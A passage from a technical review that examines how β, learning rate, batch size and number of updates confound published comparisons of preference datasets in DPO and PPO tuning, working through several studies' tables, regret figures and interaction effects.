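Before preference tuning, the model scored 56.6 for truthfulness. Training on all of StackExchange added almost 11 points, while training on an eighth of it added nothing. The kind of answers StackExchange contains therefore can't explain the gain alone. The gain also required either more distinct pairs or more updates, and the results can't show which because the cut reduced both. Nectar kept its full truthfulness gain when it was cut by two thirds. The four datasets rank in the same order by average score when cut to equal size, with UltraFeedback still first,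 so the number of updates does not explain its lead.

Some comparisons in the study are much less confounded. The 2023 Chatbot Arena dataset has 20,465 pairs and the version of AlpacaFarm with GPT-4 labels has 19,465, so the two runs differed by only 5% in their number of updates, and they used the same β, learning rate and number of epochs. The safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 after training on Chatbot Arena, but only to 89.5 after training on AlpacaFarm. This 22-point gap is good evidence that the data affected safety at those settings. PPO on the same Chatbot Arena data lowered the score only to 79.4, so the size of the drop also depended on the training method. The score averages toxicity and correct refusals, so it does not show by itself which of them got worse.

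The PPO experiments suggest that one β may not suit every case. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance fell sharply as β decreased, but with a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, performance held up at lower values. Ivison and colleagues therefore used β = 0.05 with the smaller reward model and 0.0325 with the larger one. This tuning is sensible, but their comparison of the two reward models also changes β. The best β also depended on the benchmark. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest at the lowest β they tested, where math scores had already dropped.

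Xiao and colleagues avoided unequal dataset sizes. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt from the model they wanted to tune and scored them with a reward model. They marked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Each choice of two points gives one dataset of preference pairs, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one, for 21 datasets in total. They repeated this for four starting models, which took 84 DPO runs.

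Developers usually pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on such pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 43.1% on AlpacaEval 2. When Xiao and colleagues kept the same chosen answers but took the rejected ones from two standard deviations below the mean score, the win rate rose to 48.1%. With 400 samples per prompt, the same change raised it from 42.0% to 49.1%. Every dataset had one pair per prompt, so the number of updates stayed the same, as did β and the learning rate. The improvement at these settings can therefore be attributed to the choice of rejected answers.

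The general advice to choose the rejected answer from two standard deviations below the mean rests on weaker evidence. The paper used a single β and learning rate for each starting model and reports no search for either. Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor result from pairing the highest and lowest answers to overfitting, because the training loss fell furthest on those pairs. They attribute the poor results from pairs with similar scores to underfitting, because the loss hardly fell. But overfitting and underfitting also depend on the learning rate and the length of training. One epoch may be too much for pairs that are easy to tell apart and too little for those that are hard, so the best choice of rejected answer may change with the number of epochs.

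Their theoretical argument does not settle this, because it inserts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss. DPO uses those scores only to choose which answers form a pair, and its loss depends on the policy's own log-probabilities. The repetition across models is slightly better evidence. Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with β = 0.1 and the other three models with β = 0.01, and the same kind of pair did best in most cases, although the starting model changed along with β.

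Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most in DPO and that the quality of the rejected ones may matter relatively little. This seems to conflict with the result of Xiao and colleagues, who moved the win rate by five points by changing only the rejected answers. Differences in settings, models or data could explain the conflict. Pan and colleagues state their result in the abstract without mentioning β, the learning rate or the number of epochs. By their formula for the best DPO policy, however, the size of the benefit from better chosen responses should depend on β, even if better responses always help.

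### Update counts that change with the dataset

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether a model forgets one preference objective while it learns another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for one epoch on a first objective, such as harmlessness, and then for one epoch on a second, such as helpfulness. They used four datasets and both orders, always with β = 0.3 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. But the number of updates in a stage ranged from 58 to 875, because the datasets differed in size and they used a batch size of 8 instead of 32 for UltraFeedback.

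All runs used LoRA, which adds weights called the adapter. The table shows how far these weights moved in the second stage, as a percentage of their size after the first.

| Dataset | Batch size | Updates in second stage | Movement of adapter | Movement ÷ √updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, coherence second | 32 | 58 | 4.5% | 0.60 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity second | 32 | 69 | 5.1% | 0.62 |
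| HH-RLHF, both orders | 32 | 281 | 9.1–9.2% | 0.55 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, both orders | 32 | 281 | 9.1–9.3% | 0.54–0.56 |
| UltraFeedback, both orders | 8 | 875 | 16.0–16.1% | 0.54–0.55 |

The adapter's movement grew almost in proportion to the square root of the number of updates. The number of updates can therefore explain why the adapter moved three times as far on UltraFeedback as on HelpSteer2, without reference to the objectives.

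Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the effect of later training depends on how the two objectives are related. On HH-RLHF, training for helpfulness lowered the reward margin for harmlessness (βΔ, measured against the original model) from 0.93 to 0.71. On UltraFeedback, where they regard instruction following and honesty as compatible objectives, training for honesty raised the margin for instruction following from 8.2 to 15.1. But the UltraFeedback run also used smaller batches and made three times as many updates, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable. A batch size of 32 would have given 219 updates on UltraFeedback, reasonably close to the 281 on HH-RLHF.

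The difference in direction is harder to attribute to the number of updates. Training for instruction following alone had already raised the margin for honesty to 7.5, whereas training for harmlessness alone on HH-RLHF had lowered the margin for helpfulness to −0.5. More updates would normally enlarge such effects without changing their sign, but Wang and colleagues found in RLHF experiments that a longer run can reverse one.

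Training on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF used the same batch size, β and learning rate, with about 281 updates per stage, so these settings do not confound the comparison between them. Both datasets pair harmlessness with helpfulness. After the first stage, the harmlessness margin was 0.9 on HH-RLHF and 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Later training for helpfulness reduced the margin on HH-RLHF and increased it to 16.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is the paper's best evidence that the data determined whether the model lost an earlier preference, although each result comes from one seed.

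Differences in update count also have almost no effect on comparisons between the two orders within a dataset. On HH-RLHF, both orders had the same number of updates, and the model lost 69% of its helpfulness margin when harmlessness came second but only 24% of its harmlessness margin when helpfulness came second. On HelpSteer2, the second stage had 58 updates in one order and 69 in the other, a small difference compared with the gaps between datasets.

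Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second-stage movement was almost at right angles to the first-stage adapter, which they count as evidence against a direct conflict between objectives. This measurement needs more caution because the first-stage adapters all had a norm, or overall length, of about 49, and LoRA's usual random initialization would give 48.9 before any training (224 matrices of rank 32, each adding 32/3 to the squared norm). The first-stage adapter therefore consists almost entirely of its random starting values, and most updates would be nearly at right angles to it. The paper's separate comparison of gradients does not have this flaw.

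Feng and Yang's supervised fine-tuning results show how equalizing the number of updates can help. They trained GPT-2 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing and compared runs of equal duration. Two epochs on 283,000 examples gave 86.8% accuracy, while ten epochs on 28,300 examples gave 83.3%. They attribute the higher accuracy to more diverse data, but at their batch size of 128, the first run made about 4,400 updates and the second about 2,200.

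Their results also include a 20-epoch run on the smaller dataset, which made about 4,400 updates and reached roughly 83.9%. With equal updates, the larger dataset was still about 2.9 points better. Most of the original advantage therefore came from having more distinct examples, at least in supervised fine-tuning.

### One setting swept after another

For DPO, Feng and Yang used the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. They compared three learning rates at β = 0.2, then three values of β at the best learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶. This covers five of the nine combinations, so it would miss a good combination of a higher learning rate with β = 0.5 or 0.1. It also cannot show whether the effect of β depends on the learning rate.

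Accuracy was 89.72% at β = 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5, a range of 0.06 points, or about 24 of the 40,430 questions in the development set. Each configuration had one run. The results support the claim that β between 0.1 and 0.5 hardly mattered for this task at the lowest learning rate, but not the paper's explanation that a larger β causes overly aggressive updates, particularly since the optimizer was AdamW, which normally cancels the effect of β on the size of an update.

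β may not even have acted as a KL setting here. The paper gives the DPO loss without a reference model. With only two possible labels, let z be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The loss as printed is then log(1 + e^(−βz)), while the ordinary supervised loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). At β = 1 they are identical. If the code matches the formula, it is no surprise that DPO without earlier fine-tuning reached 89.5%, almost as much as the 89.9% from supervised training.

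Feng and Yang then used the same β = 0.2 and learning rate for a different task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, with sets of 65, 97 and 325 preference pairs. The largest set used up to five rejected continuations for each of 65 prompts, and the model trained on it never improved on its starting point. They attribute this to the narrow range of prompts. However, the batch size and number of epochs were the same for all three sets, so this model also received five times as many updates as the one trained on 65 pairs. The largest gain from either of the other sets was 0.28 points of text similarity, which equals the standard deviation they measured across sampling seeds for a single model, so none of the three results is strong evidence about the effect of preference pairs.

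Xu and colleagues varied β and the data in separate experiments on HH-RLHF. They scored the answers with a reward model that was not used in training. The language model's answers scored 0.532 before preference tuning.

| Method and data | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, full dataset | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| DPO, helpfulness part only | not reported | 0.544 | not reported |
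| PPO, full dataset | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| PPO, helpfulness part only | not reported | 0.602 | not reported |

At β = 0.1, using only the helpfulness part lowered DPO's score by 0.067 points and PPO's by 0.116. On the full dataset, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered DPO's score by 0.014 and PPO's by 0.089. The four missing cells would show whether these losses are additive. For PPO they probably are not, because adding them gives a score of 0.513 for the helpfulness part at β = 0.2, below the untuned model's 0.532, whereas a stronger KL penalty should keep the policy closer to that model and its score. The experiment provides no estimate of this likely interaction.

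The differences along the DPO row are also too small to interpret. In another table, the paper reports 0.615 instead of 0.611 for DPO on the full dataset at the default β, a discrepancy twice as large as the difference between β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. Xu and colleagues also tried several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best result, so the number of updates may vary between scores. The helpfulness part also has fewer pairs than the full dataset, so two epochs on it make fewer updates at the same batch size.

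Effects were larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which each response is labeled safe or unsafe. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, the share of safe answers from DPO rose from 71.8% to 80.8%. Also removing the pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but the answers became much less helpful. β and the learning rate were the same throughout. The batch size could have changed, but differences this large still make an effect of the data plausible.

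For PPO, the first of these filters lowered the share of safe answers from 99.5% to 92.6%, the reverse of its effect for DPO. The starting model, rather than an interaction between data and algorithm, could explain part of this contrast, because the unfiltered DPO run started from a model with extra fine-tuning on safe answers and the unfiltered PPO run did not. After both filters, the PPO model often refused to answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to score only safety, and a refusal is always safe. Their explanation fits the fall in helpfulness, but they did not test whether a different β would have prevented the refusals.

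### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Li compared eight training algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, and 20 variants of DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The preference pairs came from models' own answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To isolate the effect of the loss function, Li used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all algorithms in the main comparison, and set β to 0.1 for DPO and the related methods.

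β, however, does different things in different losses. In the DPO loss, it determines how quickly the gradient fades as the preference margin grows. In IPO, a variant with a squared loss, it sets a target for the margin, 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. SimPO, another variant, has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. If g is that average for the chosen response minus the average for the rejected one, the SimPO loss is

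−log σ(βg − γ),

where γ is an additional target margin. The weight of a pair in training is proportional to σ(γ − βg), and it falls below ½ only when g exceeds γ/β.

Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced SimPO in 2024, used β between 2 and 2.5 and recommend starting with γ at half of β. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. The weight of a pair falls below ½ once g exceeds 0.5 with the recommended ratio, but only once g exceeds 5 with Li's values. At g = 5, a typical token of the chosen response is about 148 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one, a gap that few pairs of fluent answers could reach.

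As g increases from 0 to 2, the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.05 with β = 2 and γ = 1, but only from 0.62 to 0.57 with Li's values. With Li's values, training therefore keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already separates well. Using the same β for both methods gave DPO a conventional setting but SimPO a very unusual one.

In the comparison of variants, SimPO averaged 38.2% on GSM8K, against 49.8% for ordinary DPO. It was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO with the same β and γ had the best score, 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The low β evidently does not always hurt performance, but SimPO's best β may also depend on model size, and testing this would require a sweep at both sizes.

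Li gives three reasons for not tuning each variant: developers often use default values, separate searches for 20 methods would multiply the number of runs, and the results were clear enough that tuning would probably not change the conclusion. The first two are reasonable. But although Li describes the variants' settings as published defaults, the values listed for SimPO are not the ones its inventors used. SimPO also scored almost the same in the main comparison, 38.7%, which suggests that both experiments used the listed values.

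The third reason is weak because the results don't rule out sizable improvements over DPO. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference missed the corrected threshold for significance. With five runs, the standard error of DPO's own average was about one point, and a seeding fault that Li discovered later affected some of the repeated runs. The lack of a significant winner therefore does not support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss function changes scores by only about one point.

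Li's main 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, while the runs on smaller models updated all weights. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size, Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA. This made almost no difference, with SimPO scoring 6.9% and supervised fine-tuning about 18% under either method. Li calls the comparison a 2 × 2 factorial, but it lacks full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model, which exceeded the available hardware. We therefore can't tell whether LoRA matters more at the larger size. Li acknowledges the gap and considers such an effect unlikely, which is a reasonable guess based on the smaller model.

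A developer can still use these data to predict how the algorithms will perform at the stated settings, especially on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has most of the repeated runs. The data do not show whether another preference dataset would change the ranking.

By contrast, Spangher and colleagues compared 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), giving each algorithm a grid of 27 combinations of settings. This is much fairer to methods that need unusual values, and a full grid makes it possible to calculate main effects and interactions among the settings. However, the paper reports which configurations won, not how much each setting changed the outcome. A developer with time for a similar search can use such a ranking to choose an algorithm, but it does not help explain why two released models behave differently, since neither was necessarily trained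 with settings close to the winning configuration.

Choosing the best of many runs also inflates the reported score. If all 27 combinations were equally good and each were run once, the best run would still score, on average, about two standard deviations of seed noise above the mean.

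## Do the best settings change when the preference data change?

Ivison and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate on two datasets and reused those values on twelve others. This is fair to all fourteen datasets only if the settings have much the same effect on each. Mahadik and colleagues tested that assumption on two datasets. For their larger models, the best settings on one dataset were the worst on the other.

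### One grid, two datasets

Mahadik and colleagues tested every combination of three learning rates (10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They ran all nine combinations on Qwen3 models of five sizes, once on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference data used to train Olmo 3, and once on UltraFeedback. At each size, all 18 runs started from the same SFT checkpoint.

They scored every model on four chat benchmarks, graded by a language model, and seven benchmarks with fixed answers. To combine them, they converted each benchmark to standard scores and averaged all eleven. They then measured how much a developer loses by choosing the wrong settings, which they call regret:

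regret = (best score − score with the chosen settings) ÷ (best score − worst score).

The table gives the regret from using one dataset's best settings on the other dataset. The best settings in the grid have a regret of 0 and the worst have a regret of 1.

| Model size | Best on Dolci: learning rate, β | Best on UltraFeedback: learning rate, β | Regret of Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
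|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Regret is relative, so a value of 1.00 could mean a small loss if all nine models performed about equally well. On Dolci, at least, the differences were large. A larger grid on this dataset produced a 295-point Elo spread at 4 billion parameters, which is wider than the whole gain from preference tuning.

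### The interaction at 4 billion parameters

Subtracting each regret from 1 gives a score from 0 (the worst settings) to 1 (the best). At 4 billion parameters, this gives the values for four cells.

| Data | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.04 | Effect of changing the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci | 1.00 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.33 | 1.00 | +0.67 |

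The main effect of the settings is (−0.92 + 0.67) ÷ 2 = −0.125, which is small only because two large, opposite effects nearly cancel. The interaction is 0.67 − (−0.92) = 1.59, and no change of scale can remove it because the effect of the settings reverses.

These figures don't measure the effect of the data, because each dataset has its own scale. A model that scores 1.00 on Dolci could be much better or worse than one that scores 1.00 on UltraFeedback. Mahadik and colleagues have released the benchmark scores used to calculate the regrets, so anyone can work out the effect of the data without training another model.

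The best settings in the two columns differ in both learning rate and β, though at 1.7 billion parameters they differ only in β. At that size, raising β from 0.01 to 0.04 lowers the score by 0.11 of the range on Dolci and raises it by 0.25 of the range on UltraFeedback. For the larger models, the score for a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 comes from another experiment in the same paper, which applied the best Dolci settings for one model size to the others.

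At 4 billion parameters, those settings had a regret of 0.997 on Dolci. Doubling the learning rate therefore accounts for all of the regret, and raising β lowers it by about 0.08. At 8 billion parameters, their regret was only 0.287, so most of the regret comes from raising β, which adds 0.71, while quadrupling the learning rate adds about 0.29.

This split is approximate. The paper lists the same best Dolci settings for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but reports regrets of 0.028 and 0.251 for using them on the 4-billion-parameter model. The same settings cannot have two different regrets on one model, so the two analyses probably standardized the scores differently and produced different best settings.

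### Noise, the edge of the grid and the length of the run

Each combination had only one training run, and choosing winners from noisy scores creates an apparent interaction. The sum of the two regrets cannot be negative, because each winner is the best on its own dataset. If the scores were pure noise, each winner would on average score in the middle of the other dataset's range, and the regrets would add up to about 1. The sum of 1.59 at 4 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence by itself.

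The two largest models provide stronger evidence. If both rankings were random, the chance that each dataset's best setting would be the other's worst is 1/9 × 1/8, or 1 in 72. The chance of this happening at two or more of the five model sizes is about 1 in 500. The runs shared a training seed and test prompts, so their errors may not be fully independent, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

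All five Dolci winners use the lowest β in the shared grid, and all five UltraFeedback winners use the highest learning rate, so the true optima may lie outside the grid and could be further apart than the table suggests. This does not affect the interaction between the tested settings, but it means the table can't be used to recommend settings for either dataset.

A more serious problem is that the runs differed in length. Every run lasted one epoch at a batch size of 128, but Dolci has 258,622 training pairs and UltraFeedback has 60,000, so the Dolci runs made about 2,031 updates and the UltraFeedback runs about 469. A shorter run may need a higher learning rate to change the policy as much, regardless of what the pairs contain.

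The results at 8 and 14 billion parameters fit this explanation closely. The learning rate times the number of updates is 0.0020 for the best Dolci setting and 0.0019 for the best UltraFeedback setting, and both schedules have the same shape. At 4 billion parameters, the products are 0.0041 and 0.0019, but matching the Dolci product on UltraFeedback would have required a learning rate of 8.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is outside the grid.

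Other results fit less well. In a wider Dolci grid, the 14-billion-parameter model did best at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping the product equal would then require about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback, closer to the middle of the grid than to the winning value. If short runs favored high learning rates, the early checkpoints should also have favored them. But at 4 billion parameters, the final Dolci winner was already ahead after 600 updates, although the grid included learning rates two and four times as high. This comparison is imperfect because the learning rate in these runs was still high after 600 updates, whereas the UltraFeedback runs ended with it near zero.

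Run length doesn't obviously explain why the best β rose from 0.01 to 0.04, since a policy that receives fewer updates should, if anything, need less restraint. Run length may therefore account for some of the shift in learning rate, but the shift in β more likely reflects something about the preference pairs.

Even then, an effect attributed to "the pairs" could come from several differences between the runs. The Dolci runs allowed 4,096 tokens per sequence and the UltraFeedback runs 2,048, which cut long responses at different points. The SFT checkpoint had also been trained on Dolci's companion dataset, so the Dolci preference pairs may be closer to what the model had already been trained on. Repeating the grid on 60,000 random Dolci pairs with the shorter limit would remove the differences in length and truncation.

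### The same data on another model

Moving settings to a different model can be as harmful as moving them to different data. On Dolci, the best shared settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were almost the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model, giving the regret of 0.997 mentioned above. Moving settings from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion-parameter model gave a regret of only 0.287, so models closer in size do not necessarily share good settings.

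Mahadik and colleagues also compared the rankings of the nine combinations across models. The rankings for the two smallest models were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but they correlated negatively with those for all three larger models (−0.78 to −0.25). Across model families, the correlation was 0.67 between the smallest Qwen3 model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but −0.40 between the two families' 8-billion-parameter models.

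Pilot experiments on a small model can therefore mislead developers about whether the best settings depend on the data, as well as about which settings are best. At 0.6 billion parameters, the same learning rate and β worked best for both datasets, so a developer might have concluded that data and settings could be studied separately. In the same experiment at 8 billion parameters, the best settings differed between the datasets.

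### A sweep with raw scores

Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, published raw scores for four preference datasets at the same eight DPO settings. This makes it possible to calculate the data effect as well. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve math problems in four ways, and made each dataset from one of them:

- plain sampling, which generates five answers at a high temperature
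- chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for reasoning and reflection before the answer
- tree search, which explores several solution paths
- Diversified-ThinkSolve (DTS), which first lists five approaches and then writes a solution for each.

The datasets included only problems for which two or three of the five answers were correct. Each pair joined the correct answer that a reward model scored highest with the incorrect answer it scored highest. The datasets had 1,097 to 1,586 pairs, and each run lasted five epochs. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for the four learning rates tested with β = 0.01. Before tuning, the model scored 76.1%.

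| Data | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 77.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Chain of thought | 77.5 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Tree search | 77.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.1 |
| DTS | 77.5 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |

Switching from plain sampling to DTS changes accuracy by 77.5 − 77.6 = −0.1 points at the lowest learning rate and 80.5 − 75.8 = +4.7 points at the highest, for an average (main effect) of 2.3. Going from the lowest learning rate to the highest changes accuracy by −1.8 points with plain sampling and +3.0 with DTS, for a main effect of 0.6. The interaction is 4.7 − (−0.1) = 4.8 points, about twice the larger main effect.

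An analysis of variance of all 16 cells attributes 63% of the variation to the data, 7% to the learning rate and 30% to their interaction, which here includes noise. The 7% understates the learning rate's importance, because the differences between datasets depend on it. At 10⁻⁷ the four datasets are within 0.3 points of each other, and the advantage of DTS appears only at higher rates.

The remaining settings show the same pattern. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the advantage of DTS over plain sampling falls from 2.3 points at β = 0.01 to 1.9 at 0.05 and 1.0 at 0.1. At 10⁻⁷, it is between −0.1 and 0.1 for all three values of β. This fits the theory that Wang and colleagues tested in RLHF, in which settings that let the model move further from its starting point amplify whatever the data reward.

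The size of the interaction is uncertain. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the four scores were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be about 2.3 points. It is probably smaller because all models answered the same problems, but this doesn't account for variance between training seeds, since the study used only one. Each score is also the best of five epochs, so the four scores can come from different numbers of epochs. The gradual change across learning rates and values of β is more convincing than any single difference.

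DTS's advantage also disappeared when the prompt included five solved examples. With the same best settings for both datasets, the model trained on plain sampling scored 86.0% and the DTS model 85.8%. The solved examples may have supplied some of what the DTS pairs taught, such as how to lay out a solution.

Dokmeci and colleagues conclude that data matters more than the training algorithm, but their GSM8K scores don't clearly support this. With DPO and plain sampling, the best score was 77.6%. Replacing plain sampling with DTS raised it to 81.2%, and replacing DPO with SimPO while keeping plain sampling raised it to 80.7%. The half-point difference between those two scores is well within the noise.

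### β and the gap between responses

Dolci and UltraFeedback differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which difference changes the best β. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, compared two datasets that differ only in the rejected responses. The low-gap dataset is HH-RLHF, whose two responses to a prompt are often similar. For the high-gap dataset, they replaced each rejected response with one written by a small SFT model. Both datasets give the same number of updates per epoch, so run length is not a confounder.

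They trained small Pythia models from 2023 for one epoch and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the chosen responses in the test data. The table gives the win rates, in percent, from *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Rejected responses | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (low gap) | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| Replaced (high gap) | 7 | 28 | 31 |
| Effect of replacing them | −36 | −9 | −2 |

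Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the win rate by 10 points on the low-gap data and raises it by 24 on the high-gap data, an interaction of 34 points. Replacing the responses appears very harmful at β = 0.1 but seems to make almost no difference at β = 0.5. The models and the judge are old, but this is a cleaner test than swapping whole datasets, and the effect is far larger than the differences found in most data ablations.

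Wu and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to easy pairs when β is low. Fan and colleagues explain this through the gradient. In SimPO without its target margin γ, each pair's gradient has a weight of βσ(−βg), where g is again the gap in average log-probability per token. For a pair that the model already separates well, with g = 0.5, the weight is 0.38 at β = 5 and only 0.07 at β = 10. For a pair in the wrong order, with g = −0.5, it rises from 4.6 to 9.9. A larger β therefore reduces the influence of easy pairs and concentrates training on the ones the model gets wrong.

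In DPO, all margins start at zero, so β can filter pairs in this way only after training has increased the margins on easy pairs. The filtering should therefore depend on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on β.

Fan and colleagues also report that γ matters much more on low-gap data. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on low-gap data but reduced it slightly on high-gap data, from 31.5% to 30.2%. However, they used β = 2 for the low-gap data and β = 10 for the high-gap data, so the target gap per token, γ/β, fell from 3 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from 0.6 to 0.1 in the second. These ranges barely overlap, so the difference in γ's effect could come from β rather than from the data.

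### When the data choose β

If the best β depends on the pairs, a training program can adjust it automatically. Wu and colleagues proposed setting it for each batch by the rule

β = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)],

where M is the average of the batch's implicit reward gaps, M₀ is a running average of M, and α controls how strongly β responds. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose gap is 1 above the running average gets β = 0.15. The method also filters out pairs with unusually large or small gaps, so it changes the data composition along with β.

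Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, object that this rule depends on the micro-batch size, the number of pairs processed at once. Micro-batch size often depends on the available memory, so the same recipe could use different values of β on different hardware. Their method, ε-DPO, sets β for each pair. It uses the policy and the reference model to estimate whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the two responses better. It then applies β/(1 + ε), β/(1 − ε) or the unchanged β to that pair, and the average over the batch becomes the starting value for the next update.

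Small adjustments to β can add up. With ε = 0.01, β would fall from 0.1 to 0.037 if every pair lowered it for 100 updates. Training runs on two datasets could therefore start with identical settings and end with very different values of β. Lee and colleagues report better results than β-DPO and most other variants of DPO on chat benchmarks, so a developer may have good reason to accept this dependence on the data.

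Two 2026 methods adjust the margin without changing β. Liao and colleagues argue that raw log-probability gaps are a poor guide for setting the margin, because on HH-RLHF they cluster near zero and partly reflect how common a response is in general. Their rule uses how much the prompt raises each response's probability, and sets a smaller margin where this clearly favors the chosen response. Khorasani and colleagues give their preference-strength margin its own coefficient, so β no longer has to account for preference strength.

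Fan and colleagues replace β and γ with a single target ξ, a ratio between −1 and 1. They recommend choosing it from the distribution of gaps before training, at the 90th to 95th percentile for low-gap data and the 97th to 99.9th for high-gap data. Holding the settings constant could then mean using the same ξ for both datasets or using the same percentile, which are different experiments.

With any of these methods, swapping the dataset can also change the effective settings. The measured data effect then includes any change the new pairs cause in β or the margin. A developer who uses the method needs to know this total effect, but it doesn't show what the new pairs would have done at a fixed β. To measure that, one can record the values of β from the first run and replay them while training on the second dataset.

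### Can the settings reverse a verdict on the data?

In the experiments on GSM8K and HH-RLHF, changing the settings mostly changed the size of the data effect. Depending on the settings, DTS was clearly better or about equal, and the high-gap data were clearly worse or about equal. A researcher could have missed either effect by choosing the wrong settings, but would not have found a clear effect in the opposite direction.

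The regrets from Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the choice of settings could reverse which dataset produces the better model. Suppose the 4-billion-parameter regrets applied to a single benchmark, the best and worst settings were 200 Elo points apart on each dataset, and the best UltraFeedback model were 50 points ahead of the best Dolci model. With Dolci's best settings, the UltraFeedback model would lose 0.67 × 200 = 134 points and end up 84 behind. With UltraFeedback's best settings, the Dolci model would lose 184 points and end up 234 behind. The order reverses if the leading model loses more points under the other dataset's best settings than it leads by when both are well tuned.

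On MATH, a harder test than GSM8K, the better dataset in Dokmeci and colleagues' results does vary across the eight DPO settings. DTS beat plain sampling at three settings and lost at five. Its margin ranged from −2.2 to +3.0 points and averaged −0.2. With only 500 test problems, all of these differences could be noise. The paper compares the best score for each dataset, 52.4% for DTS and 52.2% for plain sampling, which hides DTS's lack of a consistent advantage.

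The number of epochs had a much larger effect. The table compares plain sampling with tree search on MATH, with the settings that worked best for each.

| Method and data | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, plain sampling | 47.4 | 50.2 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| DPO, tree search | 48.2 | 49.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| SimPO, plain sampling | 46.6 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 47.0 |
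| SimPO, tree search | 50.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

With SimPO, the tree-search data were 4 points ahead of plain sampling after one epoch, which is within the noise, but 38 points behind after five, which is not. With DPO, the gap grew from almost nothing to 14 points. A higher learning rate does not explain the collapse, because the best learning rates for tree search were slightly lower than those for plain sampling. The larger dataset does not explain it either, because three epochs of tree search made about 297 updates, fewer than the 343 in five epochs of plain sampling. A researcher would have judged the tree-search data at least as good after one epoch but rejected them after five.

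All of these outcomes are benchmark scores or win rates. These studies do not test whether the settings can also reverse a dataset's effect on answer length or refusals.

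## How much of a measured difference is noise or choice of metric?

Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination of learning rate and β only once, as did most of the studies described so far. Part of the difference between two such models may be chance. The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, also depends on what the evaluator measures.

### Three sources of spread

The training seed sets the order of the preference pairs and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added weights, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. The test prompts are a sample, and another sample would give the same model a slightly different score. Two judges can also grade the same response differently. If the model samples its words at random, its responses vary from one evaluation to the next.

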